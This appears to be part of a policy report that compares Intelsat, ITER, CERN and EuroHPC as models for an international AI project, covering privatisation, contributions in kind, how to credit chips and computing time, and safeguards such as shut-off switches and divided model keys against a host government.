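SES completed its purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025 (SES 2025). According to Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024), ITSO had told the FCC that the deal seemed likely to help Intelsat keep to its principles, but that ITSO needed a better system of funding. ITSO's brochure (2026) now describes fair access as a duty covering SES's systems. ITSO's *Report of the Director General on Possible Revisions to the Public Services* (2026) says that funding has improved over the past year, but still suggests that the contract should mention the minimum ITSO needs.

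In ITSO's view, the bodies that supervise Inmarsat and Eutelsat have had an easier time than it has. Inmarsat's supervisor, IMSO, receives its full funding at the start of each year. Eutelsat's supervisor has amended its contract with the company seven times since 2001, whereas ITSO and Intelsat struggled to agree on changes. IMSO's *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026) leaves the company's name blank, so that IMSO can offer the same terms to more than one operator.

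### What an AI project that earns revenue could expect

Intelsat had almost no competitors in the international market for more than a decade. An AI project that sold its services would have to compete with large American companies from the start, so its members might want to privatise it much sooner. A non-profit laboratory such as the European Future AI Initiative would face less pressure to privatise, unless it came to depend on sales.

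William MacAskill's plan would keep rivals out more firmly than Article XIV did. But if the United States used its majority to exempt its own companies, it could end the monopoly much as Reagan did in 1984, while its partners' money was still tied up in the project. The founders could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of them, with one vote each, to approve any exemption.

The founders of a joint AI project would also need to settle in advance who could turn it into a company. Under one route in Intelsat's amendment rule, 85 per cent of the states could ratify an amendment, whatever their share of the investment. Among MacAskill's nine founders, the eight smaller ones, with 15 per cent of the equity between them, could therefore ratify a privatisation that the United States opposed. The other route, which required two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, would suit a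 small group better. The founders should also decide whether members would keep copies of the trained model after a sale.

ITSO's experience suggests that any safety duties need secure funding before the transfer. If a company negotiates its own supervisor's budget, it can weaken the supervisor by paying less. The members could instead put part of the sale proceeds into a permanent fund. They could not rely on amending the treaty later, since a delay like the one from 2007 to 2017 would span many generations of AI models.

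Licences have bound Intelsat more effectively than ITSO's contract. Intelsat met the ORBIT Act's terms because it needed the FCC's permission to operate in the United States. In 2008 the FCC made the public duties a condition of the licences, so that no company could take Intelsat's place without accepting those duties. An AI company would also have to obey its host government, but the other members would depend on that government to act. They could ask the government to promise, in the founding treaty, to suspend the company's licence if two-thirds of the members found a serious breach of the safety rules.

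## Did the form of contribution decide cost and delay?

ITER's members first expected to switch on their reactor in 2016 and now expect to start it in 2034. Critics often blame contributions in kind. Official reviewers agree that dividing the work did harm, but also blame an unfinished design, weak management, faulty parts and the pandemic. At CERN, physicists built two huge detectors mostly from contributions in kind and stayed close to budget. Dividing the work seems to add most to cost and delay when nobody has both the authority and the money to make the parts fit together.

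### Why parts might cost more than cash

ITER's members split up work that a single buyer would have kept together, so that each member could learn from it. Korea and Europe, for example, each build part of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma, so both need their own tools, tests and trained staff.

ITER's managers also have no budget for the whole machine. Suppose a design change would save the American agency €10 million and cost the Korean agency €2 million. A manager who paid for both parts in cash would make the change and save a net €8 million. At ITER, the Korean agency would pay more for the same credit, while the American agency kept the saving. The Korean agency would have good reason to object unless somebody compensated it.

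But contributions in kind also give members a reason to control costs. Because ITER credits each part at a fixed value, a member pays all of a $1 million overrun on its part. If ITER bought everything from a common fund, the United States would pay only about $91,000 of the same overrun on an American part, and the other members would pay the rest. In theory, contributions in kind could make the whole machine more expensive even while making the parts cheaper.

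### ITER's record

Science (2014) and GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) give ITER's early dates, and ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives the later ones. A baseline is the plan ITER measures its progress against. The full fusion fuel is deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen.

| Plan | First operation | Full fusion fuel | Estimated construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signature, 2006 | 2016 | Not compared here | About $5 billion at 2002 prices |
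| Official schedule in early 2014 | 2020 | 2027 | At least €16 billion |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

Between the last two plans, ITER's start date slipped by nine years, but the date for reaching full plasma current slipped by three. The 2016 baseline scheduled only a brief test in 2025, at less than a hundredth of full current, followed by years of further assembly. Under the 2024 baseline, ITER will start with a more complete machine and reach full current in 2036.

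The cost is harder to establish. The extra €5 billion that the Director-General announced in July 2024 is for the central ITER Organization, and the members were still reviewing it at the time. BNN Bloomberg (2024) put the total at more than $22 billion. But ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* explains that governments do not have to publish what most of their components cost them. ITER records the components in its accounts at their agreed values, whatever the members paid.

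Europe's own estimate is far higher. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution would cost €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. Europe's 45.46 per cent contribution share refers to agreed values, not to what each member spends, so it can't be used to infer that ITER will cost €57 billion in total.

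ITER's assembly has gone better recently. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Europe completed its last piece of the vacuum vessel by October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). Engineers installed the seventh core section on 25–26 November, and the last two are due by the middle of 2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). Members still supply parts in kind, so this form of contribution does not prevent ITER from meeting a realistic schedule.

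### What the 2013 assessment blamed on divided work

The ITER treaty requires an outside assessment of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the third assessment in 2013 with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). In their summary, which leaked, they warned that the project "could drift out of control".

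Much of their criticism concerned relations between the ITER Organization and the members' domestic agencies. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the central staff did not treat the agencies' success as necessary to their own. Science reports that agencies in a dispute sometimes bypassed the central managers and pressured them through their governments' delegates to the Council.

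The Council made matters worse by acting only when its members were unanimous, a practice the assessors thought had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The treaty allowed weighted votes on some questions, so the members chose to give each other vetoes where it didn't require them.

Senior appointments also had to reflect national shares of the funding, and the assessors found so many managers that they recommended removing an entire level. Robert Iotti, who became the Council's chairman in 2014, admitted that "inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties".

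The assessors also found faults that could occur in any project. According to GAO, ITER's senior managers refused to change the official schedule even when their staff had drawn up more realistic ones. The assessors called the leadership weak and recommended replacing the Director-General sooner. A 2011 review had raised many of the same problems, so the Council had already had two years to act.

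In February 2014 the Council unanimously agreed to carry out reforms in response to every recommendation. The members had also begun to centralise some of the work. Since 2013, ITER has done some construction for domestic agencies, which pay for it separately. The members evidently thought the central organisation could do certain jobs better.

### Costs that a common budget would not have avoided

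When the United States signed the treaty, its officials believed the design was 80 to 90 per cent complete, but they later learned it was only about 40 per cent complete. An international review in 2007 called for extensive changes, and the Americans had to wait for new specifications before they could order their parts. A central buyer with a common budget would also have had to wait.

GAO analysed the rising cost of the American contribution. The estimate was $1.1 billion in 2005, at most $2.2 billion in 2008 and $3.9 billion in 2013. These are the additions after 2008:

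| Reason | Added cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Better knowledge of what the American parts would cost | 770 |
| Larger reserve for risks | 681 |
| Delay, caused by ITER's schedule and by limited American funding | 544 |
| Higher cash payments to the ITER Organization | 348 |
| Extra parts that the United States agreed to supply | 39 |
| Total | 2,382 |

The additions exceed the difference between the two estimates because the Americans dropped an earlier allowance of $667 million for unknown risks.

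The largest item results mostly from an early estimate that was too low. Governments had prepared the original figure for the whole reactor in order to divide the work among themselves, and it was not comparable to an ordinary American construction estimate. Dividing the work could explain part of the risk reserve, which covered dependence on other members' parts, and part of the cost of delay. Even if it explained all of both, it would account for only 51 per cent of the additions. This is not a strict upper limit, because the price of the parts may include some waste from dividing production. On the other hand, the central organisation's own cash budget also grew.

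The later delays had equally mixed causes. ITER's managers had known since 2020 that they could not start in 2025. Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General, blamed optimistic planning, poor quality, parts that were harder to make than expected, and the pandemic, which closed factories and held up shipping and inspections. The French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly in early 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

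These causes can also combine with divided work. In November 2022 ITER announced that some pieces of the vacuum vessel had the wrong dimensions at their edges, and that cooling pipes on the thermal shield had cracked. Any supplier could have made those mistakes, but when several organisations share responsibility for a part and its inspection, they may take longer to find a fault and agree on who should repair it.

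### Late money

Contributions in kind do not protect a project from governments that pay late. The 2013 American estimate assumed that the United States would limit its cash payments to the ITER Organization from 2014 to 2016 and budget $225 million a year for its whole contribution. Congress provided $199.5 million in 2014, and the Department of Energy asked for only $150 million for 2015. Officials said this amount would meet that year's commitments but not the milestones in ITER's schedule.

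The lower budgets raised the final cost because the Americans had to employ their project staff for longer. Dianne Feinstein, the senator in charge of the relevant budget, threatened to remove even the $150 million. The American agency paid its suppliers from the same budget, so a shortage could delay the parts as well as the cash.

Cash matters more once the parts arrive, since the central organisation has to pay people to assemble them. In 2021 ITER received €531 million in cash and €180 million in kind, at agreed values. Cash thus made up three-quarters of that year's contributions, although members supply most of the machine in kind. If a large member withholds its cash, finished components may sit in storage unassembled.

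CERN also ran short of money when its members cut their contributions in 1996. In 2002 it borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank to help finish the LHC. ITER could not borrow as easily, because all its members would have to agree to a loan.

### What Intelsat bought by tender

Intelsat paid cash for its satellites and invited companies to compete for the contracts. It reached every continent in 1969, five years after its founding. This is a much better record than ITER's, though Intelsat's members had hoped for basic global coverage in 1967. Two of its launches failed, one in 1966 and one in 1968.

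The first satellite is weak evidence for Intelsat's purchasing rules, because Comsat had ordered it before governments signed the 1964 agreement, as Forethought points out. The manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, had also built similar satellites for NASA, so Intelsat was buying improved versions of something that worked. ITER's members, by contrast, were building a reactor nearly ten times as large as any of its kind.

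Intelsat could also replace a failed satellite without redesigning the rest of the system. Its members kept ordering new satellites, so there is no final construction cost to compare with the $200 million they first expected to spend.

Awarding contracts by competition had a political drawback. American companies were the main contractors for the first three generations of Intelsat satellites, although Europeans held 30.5 per cent of the original investment. A European government that wanted its engineers to learn how to build satellites got little for its money. ITER's members accepted a less efficient division of work largely to avoid that result.

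### The Large Hadron Collider and its common budget

When CERN's members decided in 1996 to build the whole collider in one stage, they planned to start it in 2005. CERN estimated the cost of materials at 2.6 billion Swiss francs. A review in 2001 added about 480 million francs, including 180 million for the magnets, and CERN moved the start to 2007.

CERN first sent protons around the ring in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a large helium leak, and repairs kept the collider shut until November 2009. The first high-energy collisions took place in March 2010. The collider reached 13 teraelectronvolts only in 2015, although even the slower 1994 plan had called for 14 by 2008.

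The materials for the accelerator cost about 3.76 billion francs, 45 per cent more than the 1996 estimate. The later figure includes research, testing and work on older accelerators, so the true overrun was probably smaller. Neither figure includes the salaries of CERN's staff.

A common budget let CERN respond when something went wrong, although it did not prevent delay. CERN ordered the collider's 1,232 main bending magnets from companies in France, Germany and Italy, and it bought the superconducting cable and supplied it to all three. The work was spread over several countries, as at ITER, but CERN alone controlled the design and held all the contracts. When CERN found defects in the pipes that carry liquid helium around the ring, its own staff took over many of the repairs.

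Countries outside CERN supplied some parts of the collider in kind. In March 2007 the supports of a magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test. Engineers from both laboratories repaired the Fermilab magnets within months. In 2008 a faulty connection in CERN's part of the machine did far more damage.

### Two detectors built mostly in kind

The detectors ATLAS and CMS record what happens when protons collide in the LHC. Well over a hundred universities and laboratories built each detector, making components with money from their own governments. CERN contributed about 14 per cent of the material cost for ATLAS and 20 per cent for CMS.

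The funding agencies had set a ceiling of 475 million francs for each detector. ATLAS cost about 540 million, roughly 14 per cent over the ceiling, and CMS about 500 million, roughly 5 per cent over. Both detectors were ready to record data when the collider started in 2008. Contributions in kind therefore do not always lead to large overruns.

The comparison overstates how well the detectors did on cost and delay. Their accounts exclude the salaries of most of the physicists, engineers and students who worked on them. The collider's delay also gave them three extra years, and if CERN had finished it in 2005, the detectors might have been late.

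Several arrangements kept the work coordinated. Each funding agency signed a memorandum listing what it would supply and its agreed value. The memorandum was not legally binding, but twice a year the agencies met in a Resources Review Board, where everyone could see who had fallen behind. A committee of independent scientists examined the designs before production began. Engineers at CERN controlled the space each component could occupy and how it connected to its neighbours.

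The collaborations used shared funding as well as contributions in kind. All the funding agencies shared the cost of the largest common items, such as the magnets, so no university had to build one alone. When costs rose, the agencies could contribute more money or postpone less urgent components. CMS began operating without some of its outer particle detectors and added them in 2013 and 2014.

The people who made the parts also wanted to use the finished detector. A university team that delivered late would delay its own research and lose the respect of colleagues it would need for the next thirty years. An industrial supplier to ITER has less reason to care when the reactor starts, as long as it is paid.

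ITER could copy the review boards and the common fund, but it could not easily start running with parts missing. CMS would miss some particles without one small section of its detector, but ITER needs every section of its vacuum vessel to hold a plasma.

### How much three projects can prove

| Project | Main form of payment | Planned start | Actual start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's global system | Cash, with competitive tenders | 1967 | 1969 | No comparable final figure |
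| LHC accelerator | Cash | 2005 | 2008, and again in 2009 after the accident | 2.6 billion francs planned, about 3.76 billion spent |
| ATLAS and CMS | In kind | 2005 | 2008, with the collider | 950 million francs planned for both, about 1.04 billion spent |
| ITER | In kind | 2016 | 2034 expected | About $5 billion planned, over $22 billion by 2024 |

If the detectors are left out, projects that rely more on contributions in kind have longer delays. But those projects are also larger and more novel, so engineering difficulty alone could produce much the same pattern.

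Comparing the detectors with the accelerator is the best available test, because the same laboratory oversaw both in the same years. The detectors, which were paid for in kind, had the smaller overrun. Contributions in kind therefore do not always lead to larger overruns, but the comparison does not show that they saved money, since a detector and an accelerator are different machines with different accounts.

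The evidence against ITER's arrangement comes mainly from people who examined how it worked. They found that agencies bypassed the central managers and that the Council waited for unanimity. It is reasonable to believe that this caused delay, but nobody has built a second ITER with cash contributions, so nobody can say how much.

A planner could learn more by comparing similar components that a project obtained in different ways. If a member supplied some magnets and the project bought others of the same design centrally, comparing their prices and delivery dates would isolate the effect of the form of contribution much better than comparing a satellite with a reactor.

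### What the same delay would do to AI chips

A magnet that waits ten years for the rest of a reactor can still work as intended, but AI chips lose much of their value while they wait because manufacturers keep introducing better ones. If €1 buys twice as much computing power every two years, then after a delay of *t* years the project could replace its chips with equally powerful ones for 2^(−*t*/2) of the original price.

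| Delay | Cost of replacing €1 billion of chips |
|---|---|
| 2 years, as with Intelsat's global coverage | €500 million |
| 4 years, as with the LHC's lasting restart | €250 million |
| 18 years, as with ITER | About €2 million |

The loss occurs only if the chips arrive before the project can use them. If members deliver €1 billion of chips on time but the host connects the electricity two years late, the chips lose half their value before the first model is trained. With a cash budget, the managers could wait for the electricity and then buy twice as much computing power for the same money, though they would still have lost two years to competitors whose chips were already running.

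In other respects an AI project would be less vulnerable than ITER to a member failing to deliver. Manufacturers sell the same chips to many customers, so the project would not lose a unique design. If one of ten equal contributors supplied nothing, the others could still use 90 per cent of the planned chips, much as CMS started without some of its detectors.

A failure in the building, the power supply or the network that connects the chips could stop the whole data centre. Members could therefore supply chips in kind but pay for these shared systems in cash, and let the project's managers order them without asking every government.

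## Can computing power be counted, shared and secured as a contribution?

Governments can count chips as a contribution, but two members that spend the same amount can end up with very different shares, depending on how the project adjusts for falling chip prices. Dividing the computing time is easier, and a European supercomputing body already does it. Nobody has yet shown how to stop a host government from taking over a data centre on its territory.

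### What members could bring

Under William MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published, members of an AI project may contribute money, services or products. The draft has no rule for valuing the services and products. ITER credits each part at a value fixed years earlier, which would suit chips badly because their price falls so fast. The project would probably need a separate method for each kind of contribution:

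| Contribution | Possible basis for credit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Amount paid, at that day's exchange rate | Members may pay late |
| Chips | Market price on the day they pass a speed test | Members may hand over old stock |
| Data-centre space | Rent for similar space, once it has power | The host keeps the building |
| Electricity | Metered use at an international price | The host may set its own tariff |
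| Staff | A standard salary for each grade | Members may keep their best people at home |
| Data | A fee agreed before training | Nobody knows the value in advance, and members cannot take the data back |
| Supply of chipmaking machines | A fixed number of votes | The seller already receives the full price |

A host could influence its own credit through the price it sets for electricity. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the host earns $438 million of credit, and at $80 it earns $701 million. If votes followed credit, a host government could gain votes by raising its electricity tariff.

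ASML sells its chipmaking machines at a profit, so the Dutch government bears no cost that a project could credit. The government's contribution would be a promise to let the project's suppliers buy first, or to refuse export licences to others. The members could estimate what a rival buyer would pay for the same place in the queue, but this would be little more than a guess. It would be simpler to agree at the start on a fixed number of votes for the promise.

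### Five ways to value the same chips

Suppose that member A delivers $10 billion of new chips on the first day of a project, while member B pays $2.5 billion in cash at the start of each of four years. The project spends B's cash on chips immediately. A dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, and all the chips keep working until the end of the fourth year. By then each member has spent $10 billion. A's share of the total credit depends on the valuation rule:

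| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, credited in full on delivery | 80% | 67% | 57% | 50% |
| Purchase price of the chips, spread over four years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chips at today's replacement price, cash at face value | 80% | 59% | 40% | 26% |
| Share of the computing power now installed | 80% | 62% | 48% | 36% |
| Share of all computing done by the end of the year | 80% | 70% | 61% | 51% |

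If votes followed the first rule, then for three years A could pass any decision that needed a simple majority, which it could never do under the second rule.

The third rule is unfair to A because it marks down A's chips but not B's cash, which was also spent on chips that age. The fourth rule corrects this by treating all chips alike. A still falls behind because B bought later and got more computing power per dollar. But A's chips ran from the first day, and by the end they have done slightly more than half of all the work. A would therefore argue for the fifth rule and B for the fourth.

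The second rule keeps the shares steady and gives credit for the years in which the project can use the chips. However, by the end of the first year A has handed over four times as much as B but has no more votes than B. A would want security, such as a deposit, that B will keep paying. The members could also use different rules for votes and ownership. They might spread the purchase price to set the votes, and use the installed computing power to decide what each member receives if the project closes.

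Whichever rule they choose, the starting price should be the market price on delivery. Otherwise a member could contribute two-year-old chips that had cost it $10 billion and, in this example, receive credit for twice what they were worth. Chips that a company designs for its own use may have no market price. The project could measure how fast they train a standard model and credit them at the price of equally fast chips on sale.

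### Votes that follow use

Intelsat avoided much of this valuation problem by basing each member's investment share on its use of the satellites. An AI project could measure use by what each member paid for computing time, but a member could inflate that figure more easily than a telephone company could inflate its satellite use.

Suppose members pay $10 billion a year for computing time and one of them pays $2 billion of that, or 20 per cent. If that member spends another $1 billion on pointless calculations, its share rises to 27 per cent. If the machines were already full, the pointless work would displace $1 billion of other members' work, and the member's share would rise to 30 per cent. Under Intelsat's rules, the member would get some of the extra money back, because the charges repaid members' capital.

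Members could also shift use between countries. A telephone call starts and ends in known places, but a bank with offices in ten countries could book its AI work through any of them. A government that wanted more votes could offer such customers a tax break for booking their work through its account.

The largest computing job might be training the project's own model. The project does this on behalf of all members, so the formula would have to leave it out. Votes would then depend on how much computing power each member used to run the finished model. A country whose engineers found a way to run it on half the computing power would lose votes.

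Heavy users would also gain influence over how much computing time everyone received and how quickly the project released new models. Intelsat's members could accept a similar bias toward heavy users because more telephone traffic did little harm. In an AI project, the heaviest users might have the most to lose from a safety test that delayed a release. Averaging use over several years and capping each member's votes would reduce manipulation, but neither would remove the bias.

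### How EuroHPC shares its supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers together with national governments. Its members decide what to pay, and their payments determine their computing time, which is the reverse of Intelsat's arrangement. Its supercomputer JUPITER is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC expects another machine of that class in 2027.

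The founding regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/1173, is on the legal database EUR-Lex. It lists the European Union, 29 states and two industry associations as members, and lets four more states join on certain conditions. The associations have no votes. The Union has half the votes on the Governing Board and must cast them as one block. The states hold the other half, which the regulation divides in several ways:

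| Decision | Division of the states' half | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative budget, director, general rules on access | Equally | The Union and half of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying machines, choice of hosts | EU member states only | The Union and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for one supercomputer, or its sale or transfer | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |
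| Research and training programmes | Equally at first, then as in the second row | The Union and 55% of the states' votes, then the majority in the second row |

No decision can pass without the Union. When the board decides on a single supercomputer, the Union has 50 per cent of the votes and needs another 25 points, which is half of the states' votes. If one state covers the whole national share, it has all of the states' votes and can block any decision. If several states pay, any state that provides more than half of their combined contribution has a veto.

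An independent expert or auditor must certify members' in-kind contributions, mostly the cost of running the machines, before they count towards these votes. EuroHPC can check the valuation method if doubts remain. An auditor can establish what a host spent, but not whether an older machine was still worth running.

Computing time is shared more closely in proportion to funding than votes are. The Union may pay up to half the cost of buying and running the most powerful machines, and its share of the time matches its share of the cost. If such a machine cost €500 million over its life and the Union paid €200 million, the Union would get 40 per cent of the time but still have 50 per cent of the votes. The host state, or the group of states that paid with it, would get the other 60 per cent of the time.

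Researchers anywhere in the EU can apply for the Union's share of computing time on a EuroHPC machine, even if their own government paid nothing towards it. Public users pay nothing. Commercial users pay market prices and can have at most a fifth of the Union's time. EuroHPC thus combines national shares with something like CERN's open access.

A EuroHPC member that defaults on its payments gets a reasonable period to pay and then loses its votes until it does, whereas a CERN member state can keep its vote while it is almost two years behind. The other EuroHPC members need not cover the missing money, and any member can leave with six months' notice. EuroHPC's terms would protect the members of an AI project from unexpected bills, but they would not secure the money to finish a half-built data centre.

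### Gigafactories and the purchase of computing time

EU governments have since widened EuroHPC's work to AI. In June 2024 they added "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers for training models, according to Aletihad's *European Council adopts regulation on use of supercomputing in AI development* (2024). In January 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added the much larger gigafactories.

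A consortium, normally led by industry, builds and runs each gigafactory. The Union can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more states must pay at least as much. The governments can instead promise to buy computing time of the same value. The consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs.

In return for this public money, the Union and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, and a veto over a few decisions. The consortium manages everything else. A public governance body must approve any change in a gigafactory's ultimate ownership, any move of critical assets out of the EU and any significant change of purpose. It must also approve access agreements with foreign entities that could endanger EU security.

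On the Governing Board, the states' votes on a gigafactory's public body depend only on their financial contributions. A state may also lend computing time on its own machines to EuroHPC, but under the regulation this does not count as a contribution in kind. The EU's governments have therefore avoided the valuation problem by giving no credit for computing power.

The 2026 text also drops a restriction on military use, the 2021 rule that the supercomputers should focus on civilian applications. Even under the 2021 rules, the Union could demand direct access to the machines for its security and defence.

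EuroHPC invited bids on 30 July 2026 for up to seven gigafactories. Open Future explains that the tender uses the second form of support, so governments will buy computing time once a gigafactory is running and will own none of its chips. The operator bears the loss as the chips age, unless the governments have agreed to a fixed price. With a fixed price, governments would be paying four times the market rate after four years if computing power became as cheap as in the example above. A contract that lowered the price each year, or promised a growing amount of computing, would avoid this.

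The Union has committed €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. If the Union paid the full 17 per cent, €1 billion would cover its share of about €5.9 billion of equipment. The Commission expects each gigafactory to need at least €4–5 billion of investment, so the €1 billion would support only one or two at that rate. It could support more if the Union paid a smaller percentage.

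Bidders originally had until 12 November, and Portugal would spend up to €200 million on computing time, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of early bids is weak evidence about demand, since consortia often submit complicated bids at the last moment. By mid-November Nokia and four other companies had teamed up to bid for a site in the Nordic and Baltic region, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

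The governments may have less influence over a gigafactory than its largest customers do. According to Open Future, the tender allows large global cloud companies to reserve capacity and run their services there with considerable independence, partly outside the site's sovereignty rules. The chips will also be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. A gigafactory in Europe would therefore still depend on the American government allowing their export.

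### What a host can do

A host government controls the power supply and the police, and it can order the operator to obey it instead of the project. EuroHPC limits these risks mainly through law. It owns its most powerful machines, though national centres run them, and each hosting agreement gives the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. A state that already hosts one of the larger machines must normally wait five years before it can compete for another, so the machines are in several countries.

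An international AI project could also spread out its sites, but no court would have similar authority over the United States. MacAskill therefore relies on physical and technical safeguards: half of the computing power outside the United States, shut-off switches for the leaders of every founding country, and an encrypted model divided among the founders. He mainly worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after the project develops AGI.

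Placing half of the machines abroad is the simplest of these measures because it needs no new technology. The other founders could switch off their own half by cutting the power, and would need special switches only for the half in the United States.

### Shut-off switches

MacAskill's summary does not say how many founders it would take to shut the project down. If any one of the nine could do it, each would have a veto, and one government's mistake could stop the whole project. If each founder had a 2 per cent chance a year of using its switch wrongly, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. Requiring several founders to act together would make accidents rarer but would also give the host more time to respond.

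If a shutdown switch waited for a signal from abroad, the host could defeat it by disconnecting the cable. That would not work against Nick Bostrom's version, in which data centres stop unless they keep receiving permission. But the host could still try to replace the software or circuits that check for permission. To prevent this, engineers would have to build the check into the chips so deeply that the host government could not remove it, even with the chips in its possession and probably their designers under its jurisdiction. No project has shown that a switch can withstand that kind of attack.

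A switch also stops only the computers connected to it. If the host had already copied the model, it could run the copy elsewhere.

### Dividing the model among the founders

The encrypted files are supposed to prevent such copying. Under MacAskill's proposal, the founders could decrypt the model only if two-thirds of them, or six of the nine, agreed. Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret in this way since the 1970s.

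Suppose the key to the model is the number 7, and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. The project draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the founders one point each from (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7, but one founder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the project wants to require six founders to agree, it uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

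If six of the nine parts were required to unlock the model, any four founders could keep it locked. If four founders lost their parts, nobody could unlock it unless the project had kept secure backups. Six of the eight smaller founders could also unlock the model without the United States, which might refuse to accept this while paying for more than half of the project. The designers could require the United States' part for every decryption, but then the United States could keep the model from everyone else.

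The model is harder to protect when the project uses it, because ordinary chips need the decrypted numbers to calculate with them, both in training and afterwards. Once six founders had unlocked the model, the host could reach a working copy in the data centre. The company training the model would already have needed a working copy throughout training.

Some chips can keep a model encrypted until it is inside the processor. This helps against a dishonest technician, but less against a government that can take the hardware apart or pressure the manufacturer. Cryptographers can also compute on divided data without reassembling it, but this takes far more computing and communication, and nobody has shown that it is practical for training the largest models. MacAskill proposes the divided files only "if technically feasible".

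The founders could test these safeguards before relying on them. They could give a team of engineers full physical access to a small data centre and a large reward for extracting a harmless model or disabling the switch. The test could expose weaknesses, but if the engineers failed, that would not prove that a government with more time and money would also fail.

### The scale of private spending

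Suppose, for illustration, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together make $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, including $145 billion by Meta. That would be about $2 billion a day. Not all of it would be for AI, and most of the data centres would serve customers rather than train a single model. The gap between these companies and existing joint projects would still be enormous. The following comparison takes a euro as $1.17 and a Swiss franc as $1.25:

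| Budget | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| ITER Organization, contributions received in 2021 | €711 million | 10 hours |
| EuroHPC, yearly average for 2021–27 if states match the Union's maximum | €1.2 billion | 16 hours |
| CERN, members' contributions for 2026 | 1.2 billion francs | 18 hours |
| All the planned gigafactories | €30 billion | 17 days |
| The largest training run by 2030, in MacAskill's estimate | $1 trillion | 16 months |

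ITER's figure counts components at their agreed values, so its members spend more than the figure shows. Even if they spent ten times that figure, the four companies would spend the same amount in about four days.

A consortium with CERN's budget could not build the most capable general-purpose models, but it could test other developers' models, study how to control them and train smaller models for science. Some of that work would depend on access to the developers' best models, which no voting rule in the consortium's council could guarantee.

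In this illustration, a project on MacAskill's terms would need $145 billion a year to match even Meta. The United States would have to supply about $75 billion and the eight smaller founders $22 billion, in line with their equity, leaving $48 billion for later investors. MacAskill wants still more, since he proposes training runs three or ten times as large as would otherwise take place. Governments have never paid for a joint technical project on that scale in peacetime.

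Private spending also weakens the case for putting half the machines abroad. If the United States broke with its partners and kept a copy of the model, it could replace the lost half by taking over some of its companies' data centres. Those companies will probably add more computing power in a few months than a medium-sized consortium would own.
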